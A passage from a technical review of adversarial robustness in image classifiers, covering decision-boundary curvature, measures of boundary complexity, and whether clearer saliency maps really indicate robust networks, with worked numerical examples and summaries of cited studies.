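A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A drinking straw, for example, is curved around its width and straight along its length. To measure the curvature of a decision boundary at a point in one direction, we can cut the boundary with a plane that contains both that direction and the perpendicular to the boundary. The curvature is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle that best fits the resulting curve at that point. The principal curvatures are the curvatures in a particular set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest curvature, and they determine the curvature in every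 other direction. A straw of radius r has two, 1/r and 0. The boundary between two CIFAR-10 classes has 3,071 at each point, and their average is the mean curvature.

Let F again be the correct class's logit minus the rival's, so that the boundary is at F = 0. The curvature in a direction v along the boundary is

−(second derivative of F along v) / ‖∇F‖₂.

For F(x) = 4 − x₁² − x₂², the boundary is a circle of radius 2. The second derivative is −2 in every direction and the gradient has length 4 on the circle, so the curvature is 2/4 = 0.5, the reciprocal of the radius. Multiplying F by ten multiplies both the second derivative and the gradient by ten, so the curvature does not depend on the scale of the logits.

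The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary the image is on. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, curvature is positive where the boundary wraps around the image, like a circle seen from inside, and negative where it bends away, like a circle seen from outside. If the closest boundary point is 1 unit from the image and an attacker moves at 45 degrees to that direction, the attacker meets a flat boundary after 1.41 units and one that wraps around the image with radius 2 after 1.16 units. The attacker never meets a boundary that bends away with radius 2.

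The boundary distance is 1 in all three cases, so an attacker who knows the direction of the nearest boundary point needs the same size of perturbation in each. Curvature affects how many other directions also work. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses this to explain how a single small perturbation can fool a network on most images. It proves that such perturbations exist if the boundaries near most images have enough positive curvature in the same directions.

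### Measurements of curvature

The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero except at the creases. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth unit, the ELU, in place of the ReLU. They measured curvature at boundary points in ten directions for each of 50 images.

The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial versions than between two test images, and more curved within the slices found by the search than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, most strongly near images. The WideResNet gave similar results, but Paiton and colleagues tested it on only ten images with eight directions each.

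After standard training, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative. A boundary can have negative mean curvature and still be close in 50 perpendicular directions. A square whose sides bulge inwards is a two-dimensional example. Its boundary is close to the centre along both axes, bends away from the centre at each closest point, and extends farther out at the corners. Paiton and colleagues found some images for which the boundary was much farther away between the search directions. The distance to the boundary between those directions also varied more after standard training than after adversarial training.

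Part of the flattening could be an effect of distance. If a boundary keeps its shape but becomes five times larger, it is five times farther from the image and has a fifth of the curvature. Positive curvature at the closest boundary point also cannot exceed one divided by the distance, because otherwise neighbouring points would be closer to the image. The limit is 10 for a boundary 0.1 away and 1.25 for one 0.8 away. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary would show whether the boundary's shape had also changed.

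The earlier paper *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) found a similar link between curvature and vulnerability. It measured the boundaries of two older convolutional networks near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundaries were almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and different images shared many of these curved directions. For one of the networks, 200 of the shared directions accounted for 0.64 of the length of adversarial perturbations and 0.25 of the length of random ones.

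The exact curvatures in that study are less certain. Paiton and colleagues tested several formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. Their own formula was correct apart from rounding. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, which uses the gradient without scaling it to length one, was wrong by up to 150,000. Fawzi and colleagues print the same unscaled gradient, though the error may be only in the text and not in their code. A third formula, from a 2016 study of random networks, was much more accurate than Paiton and colleagues' criticism suggests. Its errors are exactly what one extra zero among the curvatures would cause, which hardly matters when there are 3,072 values.

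The signs of the curvature values may not be comparable either. Fawzi and colleagues also report a bias towards negative curvature, but their printed formula gives a negative value to a boundary that wraps around the image, while Paiton and colleagues' convention gives it a positive one.

Fawzi and colleagues cite the same 2016 study as finding that, in networks with random weights, the largest principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth. The trained ResNet-50 and WideResNet had similar results, with no sign of such growth, but 50 and 70 layers are too close together for a good test.

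### Curvature of the loss

Sun (2026) points out in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* that the curvature most commonly used in papers on robustness is that of the loss or the scores, not that of the decision boundary. The two can differ. For example, the classifier F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has a straight boundary, but its loss log(1 + e^(−F)) is curved. On the boundary, the second derivative of the loss along the gradient is 6.25. Multiplying F by ten raises it to 625 without moving the boundary.

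The curvature of the loss still affects how large a change an attacker needs. Suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by 1, and the slope of the loss at the image is 1. If the slope stays constant, the attacker needs a change of 1. If the second derivative is 4, the loss gets steeper along the way, and a change of 0.5 is enough.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and then for 20 more passes on adversarial examples. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around 100 test images. In slices that included the shortest route to the boundary, the boundary was also flatter and farther from the image. With ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 0.2% to 56.9%.

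One-step and many-step attacks also became almost equally effective. The network scored 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD before the extra training, and 61.0% and 56.9% afterwards. The five-layer CBR-LargeT showed the same pattern on chest X-rays, which could mean its loss is also nearly linear there.

To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks on clean images with a penalty on the curvature of the loss. The penalty grows with the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point. At ε = 8, ResNet-18's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 36.3% with this penalty, 43.7% with adversarial training and 0.0% with standard training. Flattening the loss therefore produced most of the robustness that adversarial training gives, at least against PGD. The experiment does not isolate the effect of flattening the boundary.

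### Three meanings of "complicated"

Rodriguez and colleagues write that adversarial training makes boundaries more complicated, which could mean that the boundaries are more curved, have more pieces or border more classes. Their maps cannot show which of these is meant.

If "complicated" means curved, Paiton and colleagues' measurements contradict the claim, at least for CIFAR-10. They did not test medical images. A greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 16 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so an approximate search could miss more of the nearby boundary. But they measured the network's real boundary, whereas the bends in Rodriguez and colleagues' maps come from t-SNE and the nearest-neighbour classifier.

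The evidence on the number of pieces is mixed. Piwek and colleagues counted the pieces exactly and found that adversarial training reduced their number in both the spiral experiment and an experiment with nine overlapping clusters of points in a plane. For the clusters, the average over ten runs fell from 43 to 36, a difference of about three standard errors. The reduction was larger for the spiral but is harder to interpret, because standard training sometimes failed to learn the spiral. Its average accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 99.35% for adversarial training, so some of the extra pieces under standard training may belong to incorrect boundaries.

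A boundary with few pieces can still classify poorly. Before any training, the network for the clusters averaged only 29 boundary pieces and was right half the time. During training, the number of pieces generally rose, then fell and levelled off, so comparing networks at different stages could be misleading.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which robustness rose as the number of linear regions near the data fell. This number is not a count of boundary pieces, and the paper notes that its theory may not fully explain the link between the number of regions and robustness.

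*Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of pieces. In a two-dimensional illustration of its reasoning, an image lies at (0, 0) and the two nearest images of another class lie at (−3, 1) and (3, 1). A straight line can separate the first image from the other two. But an attacker with a budget of 1 can move that image to (0, 1), halfway between the other two, where no straight line separates it from both. If the network must still give the moved image its original label, the boundary has to bend.

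For each CIFAR-10 image, Kienitz and colleagues took the 3,072 nearest images of another class and found the weighted average of them that lay closest to the image. The smallest such distance in the training set was 0.578. They prove that robustness to Euclidean perturbations larger than this requires a boundary with more pieces, provided the attacked images keep their true class. Paiton and colleagues trained with a perturbation size of 0.5, which is just below the threshold, so the theorem does not apply to it. The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, well above the threshold.

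The condition about the true class often fails. Most of the weighted averages that Kienitz and colleagues inspected were blurred pictures with no recognisable object, so they have no correct label. On MNIST, the smallest distance was 1.654, more than half the smallest distance between two digits of different classes (1.199). The argument therefore does not show that a robust boundary needs extra pieces.

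Kienitz and colleagues then tested 13 adversarially robust networks on 132 of the CIFAR-10 averages and compared them with the same designs retrained in the standard way. For the four designs they show in detail, the robust networks gave the average the same label as the original image in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the retrained networks. If a network also classifies the surrounding images correctly, giving the average the original image's label means that its boundary bends between them. Robust networks therefore have more of these bends. But Kienitz and colleagues did not count the pieces of any boundary, and a robust network could have fewer pieces overall.

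Fragmentation counts the class regions in a single plane. It need not agree with other measures of complexity, such as the boundary's area, which grows when the boundary folds back and forth. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) measures the high-dimensional equivalent of area near the data. In convolutional networks, a smaller value went with higher accuracy, but the relationship was less stable in fully connected networks. The paper compares area with accuracy, so it does not settle how area relates to robustness.

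To estimate the number of neighbouring classes, Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong class each of the 50 perturbations produced. They summarised the results by entropy, which is zero if every perturbation leads to the same class and highest if all the wrong classes are equally common. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the average entropy from 1.52 to 1.70. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes, including cat (1.56 to 1.97) and deer (1.41 to 1.98), and fell for bird and ship. In the WideResNet, the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66, with increases for only six classes.

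A boundary that borders more classes is more complicated in one sense, even if it is flatter. But the effect is small and was measured on ten images per class. It may also reflect distance, because the adversarially trained networks needed longer perturbations, which can reach classes farther from the image.

Having more neighbouring classes can also make a network easier to attack. Qian and colleagues note that a classifier with two classes can appear more robust than one with many simply because an attacker has fewer boundaries to choose from. But this sense of "complicated" cannot explain Rodriguez and colleagues' X-ray and dermoscopy maps, because those tasks have only two classes and each class has one possible neighbour before and after adversarial training.

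## Why robust networks tend to have clearer saliency maps

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images and, at least on CIFAR-10, flattens it. It also changes the saliency maps, which often show scattered bright specks after standard training and the outline of the object after adversarial training. Rodriguez and colleagues treated a focused map as a sign of robustness when they compared their five-layer network with ResNet-50. Whether that is justified depends partly on which method produced the map and on what "clear" means. A clear map may highlight few pixels, resemble the image, highlight the object, or stay the same when the image changes slightly.

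### Four kinds of saliency map

The plain gradient ∇f(x) of a score f describes only the immediate surroundings of one image, and in a network with many bends it can be very different a short distance away. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with random noise eᵢ added:

(1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + eᵢ).

The noise that SmoothGrad adds to an image usually has a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). *SmoothGrad* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, reports that training on noisy images also made maps sharper, and that combining the two gave the most coherent maps.

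Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image b, often a black one, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from b to the image x. Pixel i receives

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

The values for all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, so the map divides the whole difference in score among the pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) derived the method from conditions that a good map should meet. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that only this method meets them. However, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave four sets of conditions that single it out within a class of methods. The user still has to choose the baseline, b.

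Grad-CAM uses the activity of a late convolutional layer, which in ResNet-50 is a 7 × 7 grid with many channels. It weights each channel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, averaged over the grid. It then adds up the weighted channels, keeps the positive values and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. A Grad-CAM map is therefore always coarse and smooth, and looks tidier than a pixel gradient even for the same network.

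The first three methods can disagree about an image with only two pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 10 and the network computes

F(x) = 4x₁ − 4·max(0, x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 3.

The first pixel matters four times as much as the second until it reaches 1, and beyond that it has no effect. At the image (2, 2), F is 3, and the methods give these values:

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
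| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline (10, 10) | 0 | −8 |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. A small change to the first pixel doesn't change the output, so its plain gradient is zero. SmoothGrad's noise takes the first pixel below 1, where the slope is 4, in about 16% of the copies, so the average gradient is 0.63. On the line from black to the image, the slope is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives the first pixel 2 × 2 = 4. On the line from white, the first pixel never falls below 2, so it gets 0.

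### The gradient and the nearest boundary

Wang and colleagues, who described how a gradient can be perpendicular to a boundary that doesn't exist, use the same geometry to explain why robust networks have clearer saliency maps. They argue that a map should show the direction perpendicular to the nearest piece of the decision boundary, because the image's position along that direction determines which side it is on. In a linear classifier, the gradient always has this direction, and so do SmoothGrad and the integral in Integrated Gradients.

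In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image depends only on the linear region that contains the image, and the nearest boundary may be in another region. The boundary of the two-pixel network has a horizontal piece along x₂ = −1 and a slanting piece along 4x₁ + x₂ = 3, which meet at x₁ = 1. (Real pixels cannot be negative, but the network is defined for negative values too.) The image is 1.70 from the slanting piece and 3 from the horizontal one. A map perpendicular to the nearest piece would be (4, 1), but the gradient at the image is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the horizontal piece. Adding 2·max(0, −x₂) to F removes the horizontal piece without changing the gradient at the image, so the gradient is then perpendicular to a line where there is no boundary. Many-step attacks outperform FGSM, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that this often happens in real networks.

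Their Proposition 1 limits the error when the gradient changes slowly. Let g(x) be the gradient at the image, x′ the nearest boundary point and n the gradient there. Suppose that for every point z within a distance δ of the image,

‖g(z) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ · ‖z − x‖.

If x′ is also within δ, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x′ − x‖.

The proof only substitutes x′ for z, so the result depends entirely on the premises. λ has to be small, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at each bend, and λ must be at least the size of the jump divided by the distance to the bend. In the two-pixel network, the gradient jumps by 4 at a distance of 1, so λ is 4 and the proposition bounds the error by 4 × 1.70 = 6.8. The actual error is 4, so the bound is correct, but it is useless because it exceeds the length of n, which is 4.1.

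The slow change also has to continue as far as the boundary, which is why x′ must lie within δ. And g has to be the gradient of the difference between two class scores, but Wang and colleagues use the gradient of one class's logit, which is not necessarily perpendicular to the boundary when there are several classes.

Robustness increases the distance ‖x′ − x‖, so it does not automatically make the limit smaller. In Paiton and colleagues' measurements, adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther from the images, so λ would have to fall by a larger factor for the limit to shrink. That is plausible, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss.

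The same reasoning gives SmoothGrad a geometric meaning. A network's SmoothGrad map is the plain gradient of a smoothed network, which averages the original network's output over noisy copies of the input. For one-layer ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much this gradient differs between an image and the nearest point on the smoothed network's boundary. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. However, the smoothed network's boundary can differ from the original's. In the two-pixel example, the SmoothGrad map approaches (2, 1) as σ grows and never reaches the (4, 1) of the original boundary.

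To test the account, Wang and colleagues ran several attacks on each image and took the closest successful result as the nearest boundary point. They then compared the gradient at the image with the gradient at that point. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the two differed by 59.96 after standard training and by 1.23 after adversarial training. On ImageNet, they differed by 8.48 after standard training and by between 0.41 and 2.25 after three versions of adversarial training. Some of this drop may reflect smaller gradients rather than a change in direction. Two vectors of length one can differ by at most 2, so Wang and colleagues evidently did not scale the gradients to the same length. The angle between the two gradients would be a better measure.

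They also checked whether the maps fall on the object, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which a box marks the object. They added their own method, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, which uses the nearest boundary point as the baseline, so the user does not have to choose between a black and a white one. For the two-pixel image, it gives (2.59, 0.41). The table shows the share of each map's total that falls inside the box for ResNet-50.

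| Map | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient at the image | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary point | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

All five maps put a larger share of their total on the object after adversarial training. However, the first two rows are a problem for the geometric account. If standard networks have unclear maps because the gradient misses the direction of the nearest boundary, taking the gradient at the boundary should help, but it made no difference. Wang and colleagues reply that a single piece of the boundary carries too little information, and their integrated version, which passes through several regions, does score higher. A simpler explanation is that adversarial training changes the boundary itself, so that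 the direction perpendicular to it involves the object more.

As a baseline for these scores, a uniformly bright map would score the share of the picture that the box covers. That share was up to 80% in these photographs, so the 0.47 for a standard network may be no better than chance.

### Resemblance between image and map

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, defined clarity as resemblance to the image. Their measure, alignment, is

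α(x) = |x·∇F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖,

which equals the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between image and map, ignoring its sign. For a linear classifier without a constant, F(x) = w·x, this is exactly the formula for the distance to the boundary. The hypothesis is that alignment also grows with boundary distance in deep networks.

A constant term breaks the equality between alignment and distance. For F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at the point (3, 2), the alignment is 17/5 = 3.4 and the distance is 2.4. Constants have the same effect in ReLU networks. Without them, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the score, so F(x) = x·∇F(x). Dividing both sides by the gradient's length shows that the linear estimate of the distance equals the alignment. With constants, F(x) = x·∇F(x) + β, where β is their combined contribution, and the estimated distance can exceed the alignment by up to |β|/‖∇F(x)‖.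 The hypothesis should therefore hold best where β is small. Using the predicted class's logit in place of F, as Etmann and colleagues do for ordinary maps, weakens the connection further.

They trained 16 digit classifiers and fine-tuned several copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying how strongly they penalized the gradient of the loss. A stronger penalty made a network more robust. For each network, they attacked 1,000 images to estimate how far the images were from the decision boundary. Median alignment rose with median distance on both data sets, though on MNIST it eventually levelled off.

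The relationship was much weaker for individual images. Alignment and estimated distance were closely correlated on MNIST, but none of the ImageNet networks showed a visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the networks' non-linearity. On ImageNet, x·∇F(x) was typically about 40% of the size of F in the least robust network and almost 100% in the most robust, so the penalty also made the networks behave more like the linear example. On MNIST, this share dropped sharply at a median distance of about 2.4, where alignment stopped rising. For photographs, then, a clearer map of one image is poor evidence that the image is farther from the boundary, and Rodriguez published only one X-ray map per network.

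Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity, because it depends on where the brightness scale starts. If we subtract 1 from every brightness value in the example, the image (3, 2) becomes (2, 1) and the same classifier becomes 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2. The alignment falls from 3.4 to 2, but the saliency map and the distance to the boundary stay the same.

### Why per-pixel attacks lead to sparse maps

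A saliency map is sparse if a few pixels account for most of its total. Adversarial training with a limit on each pixel's change favours sparse maps, and a linear model shows why. The worst perturbation within a limit of ε lowers w·x by ε·‖w‖₁. For a gradient w of a given Euclidean length, this drop is smallest when the gradient is concentrated on few pixels. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the drop is ε·‖w‖₂, so concentrating the gradient doesn't help.

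*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two-layer ReLU networks. In the limit where the training set and the width grow while the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ plus a measure of the size of the weights. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training and assumes that training finds the best possible weights.

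Their experiments with deeper networks support this. Training with a larger per-pixel budget made the gradients of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet sparser on the Hoyer scale, which compares ‖g‖₁ with ‖g‖₂ and so ignores the overall size of the gradient. Training with a Euclidean budget did not increase Hoyer sparsity. Yet the robust ResNet-50 whose maps fell more on the object in Wang and colleagues' table was trained with a Euclidean budget. Sparse maps and maps that fall on the object therefore appear to be separate results of adversarial training, with different causes.

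### Stability and a test with people

Sparser maps are not better in every respect. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured the sparsity of the maps with the Gini index. The index is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if a single pixel accounts for the whole total.

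They measured stability in two ways. One compares the maps of an image before and after adding random noise that leaves the label unchanged. By this measure, adversarial training made maps more stable on all three data sets. The other, relative output stability (ROS), divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the largest value among nearby images with the same predicted label. A lower ROS means a more stable map. The results for the plain gradient were:

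| Data set | Measure | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training raised both sparsity and ROS on every data set. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps less stable relative to the network's output. But ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so it can rise even when the map becomes steadier. If a perturbation changes a standard network's map by 20% and its logits by 0.10, the ratio is 2. If it changes a robust network's map by 15% and its logits by 0.05, the ratio is 3. Robust training is meant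 to keep the logits from changing much, so it tends to shrink the denominator. ROS also divides the change in each pixel's saliency by its original value, which inflates the result for sparse maps with many values near zero.

The last column shows the proposed remedy, a smoothing block added after the network's first block. It blurs each channel with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the unblurred ones. The smoothing block clearly lowered ROS on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues give the smoothed network's ROS as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, and only the second is better than the standard network's 4.25.

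They then showed the plain-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network had produced which map. The students rated 60 maps, for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 after standard training, 2.99 after adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's as the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard one's.

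People find the maps of robust networks clearer, but smoothing improved the ratings without making the networks more robust. Accuracy under PGD was 54.3% without smoothing and 53.9% with it on CIFAR-10, and 67.7% and 66.8% on Fashion-MNIST. The students' preference between the networks with and without smoothing would have been a poor guide to which one resists attack better.

The case study in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) found a similar contrast in Grad-CAM maps for three example images. The standard network's maps were scattered, and became more scattered under PGD. The maps of a network trained on both attacks and explanations stayed on the object, but the comparison cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

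### Does a clear map mean a robust network?

Robust networks tend to have clearer saliency maps, but a clear map doesn't guarantee that a network is robust. For example, the one-pixel networks F(x) = 4 − x and G(x) = 4 − x − 5·max(0, x − 1) have the same map at x = 0, but the decision boundary is 4 away for F and only 1.5 away for G. A map's clarity also depends on the method used to produce it, since SmoothGrad can clean up a map without changing the network.

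A weaker claim might still hold, namely that training a network to have clear maps tends to make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without training on attacked images. They added a penalty that is small when the gradient of each class's logit points in a chosen target direction. One simple target is the direction from the training image towards a fixed example of the class. A more elaborate one comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks use AutoAttack.

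| Training | Clean images | Euclidean budget 0.5 | Per-pixel budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient towards one example per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Gradient from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel budget | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

The gain in robustness is large, and faulty gradients are unlikely to explain it because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. Increasing the penalty's weight made the gradients look more meaningful and the network more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets even beat adversarial training, by 43.53% to 28.30% under a per-pixel budget of 4/255.

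It is less certain that clarity caused the robustness. A target that points from the image to a fixed example changes slowly as the image changes, so the penalty may have helped mainly by making the gradient change slowly too. Scrambling the targets is one way to test whether their content matters.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues ran that control in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks to match a target map for the correct class and to keep the gradient small. Some targets came from an adversarially trained network, some from a standard one, and some were robust maps with their pixels shuffled. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD. All rows except standard and adversarial training use SmoothGrad maps as targets.

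| Training | Clean images | Euclidean budget 80/255 | Per-pixel budget 4/255 | Per-pixel budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00 | 11.84 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Scrambled maps from a robust network | 85.70 | 58.20 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| Maps from a standard network | 84.39 | 53.84 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.69 | 63.71 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial | 90.34 | 75.14 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

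Training with scrambled maps gave most of the benefit against the Euclidean attack, probably because it also shrank the gradient. The content of the maps mattered more against the per-pixel attacks. On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell as Noack and colleagues scrambled more of the pixels, even though the gradients became smaller. Small gradients therefore cannot fully explain the robustness.

But the useful maps all came from a network that was already robust. SmoothGrad maps from a standard network did no better than scrambled ones, although averaging removes much of their noise. This suggests that the new network learned something about the robust network's behaviour, and that clean-looking maps were not enough. Noack and colleagues think more than copying is involved, because SmoothGrad targets mostly worked better than plain gradients from the same robust network. But SmoothGrad draws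 on the robust network's behaviour over a wider area around each image, so it may give the new network more to copy.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found meaningful gradients in networks made robust by averaging over noise, so adversarial training is not the only way to produce them. But more robustness does not always bring clearer gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, intermediate and excessive robustness, and reports that they affect gradients and accuracy differently.

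These studies mainly compare ways of training the same network design, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues used maps to compare a five-layer network with a fifty-layer one. Even among their adversarially trained ResNets, the less robust network had the more focused maps on two of the three data sets.

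## Tests of whether saliency maps show what a network relies on

Rodriguez and colleagues took the five-layer network's focused saliency maps as a sign that it had learned better features than ResNet-50. That conclusion rests on a chain of inferences:

saliency on the lesion → reliance on the lesion → use of robust features → resistance to attack

A saliency map may mark pixels that did not produce the prediction. Even a network that does rely on the lesion may be vulnerable to attack, because the feature it uses there may be one that a small perturbation can change.

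### Retraining on selected pixels

If a map marks the pixels a network relies on, those pixels should be useful for classifying the image. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, turned this idea into a test called DiffROAR. They train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Then they make two copies of the data set. One keeps only the top k per cent of each image's pixels, the other keeps only the bottom k per cent, and all other pixels become zero. Finally, they train a new network of the same design on each copy and compare the two:

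DiffROAR(k) = test accuracy with the top k% − test accuracy with the bottom k%.

The result is positive if the ranking puts the more useful pixels first, and it averages zero if the ranking is random. Shah and colleagues retrain because the original network was not trained on images with most pixels blanked out, so it might misclassify them only because they differ from its training images.

For networks with standard training, the results depended on the data. DiffROAR was positive for a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar network's saliency maps ranked pixels no better than chance at most values of k. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the brightest pixels in the saliency map were less useful than the dimmest.

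Adversarially trained networks did much better. Their scores were mostly positive and rose with the perturbation budget used in training. On the house-number images, with k = 10%, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network.

DiffROAR measures how useful pixels are to a new network, which may not use the same pixels as the original. The pattern of blanked-out pixels depends on the original network's prediction, so it may also give the new network a clue to the class. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which features a network has learned from real data, so they also built a data set for which those features are known.

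### Images with a known answer

Each image in this data set, BlockMNIST, has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The trained networks classified 99.99% of images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit.

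The gradient nevertheless highlighted both blocks after standard training, but only the digit after adversarial training. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' maps also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that a standard network's gradient for one image also marks places where useful features appear in other images, which they call feature leakage. They proved that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer.

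A gradient saliency map can mark a pixel that contributed nothing to the prediction. For example, the two-pixel classifier F(x) = x₁ + x₂ gives the image (2, 0) a score of 2, all of it from the first pixel. The gradient is (1, 1), so the map marks both pixels equally. This correctly shows that an attacker could lower F by changing either pixel, but it doesn't show which pixel produced the prediction.

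Pneumonia appears in different parts of the lungs in different patients, so a scattered map of one X-ray could partly mark places where the disease appears in other patients. ResNet-50's map might therefore be scattered even if the network relied on the diseased area. The BlockMNIST experiment did not vary depth within one design, so it cannot show whether a fifty-layer network has more feature leakage than a five-layer one.

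Research on brain scans provides similar evidence. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) made artificial scans in which they knew exactly which spots distinguished three classes. Every network they trained classified all the test scans correctly, but their saliency maps differed widely in how well they matched those spots.

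They then trained networks to recognise which of seven tasks a person was doing from real scans of brain activity. A convolutional network was right 98.39% of the time after standard training and 98.07% after adversarial training, which was not a statistically significant difference. The adversarially trained network's maps matched the estimated informative activity significantly better than the standard network's maps did. They also matched it more closely than the maps of an adversarially trained network with the same layers but no non-linear units, so the ability to learn a more complicated function did not make the maps worse.

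### Randomised weights and labels

A saliency map cannot explain what a network has learned if it stays the same when the learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this in two ways. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

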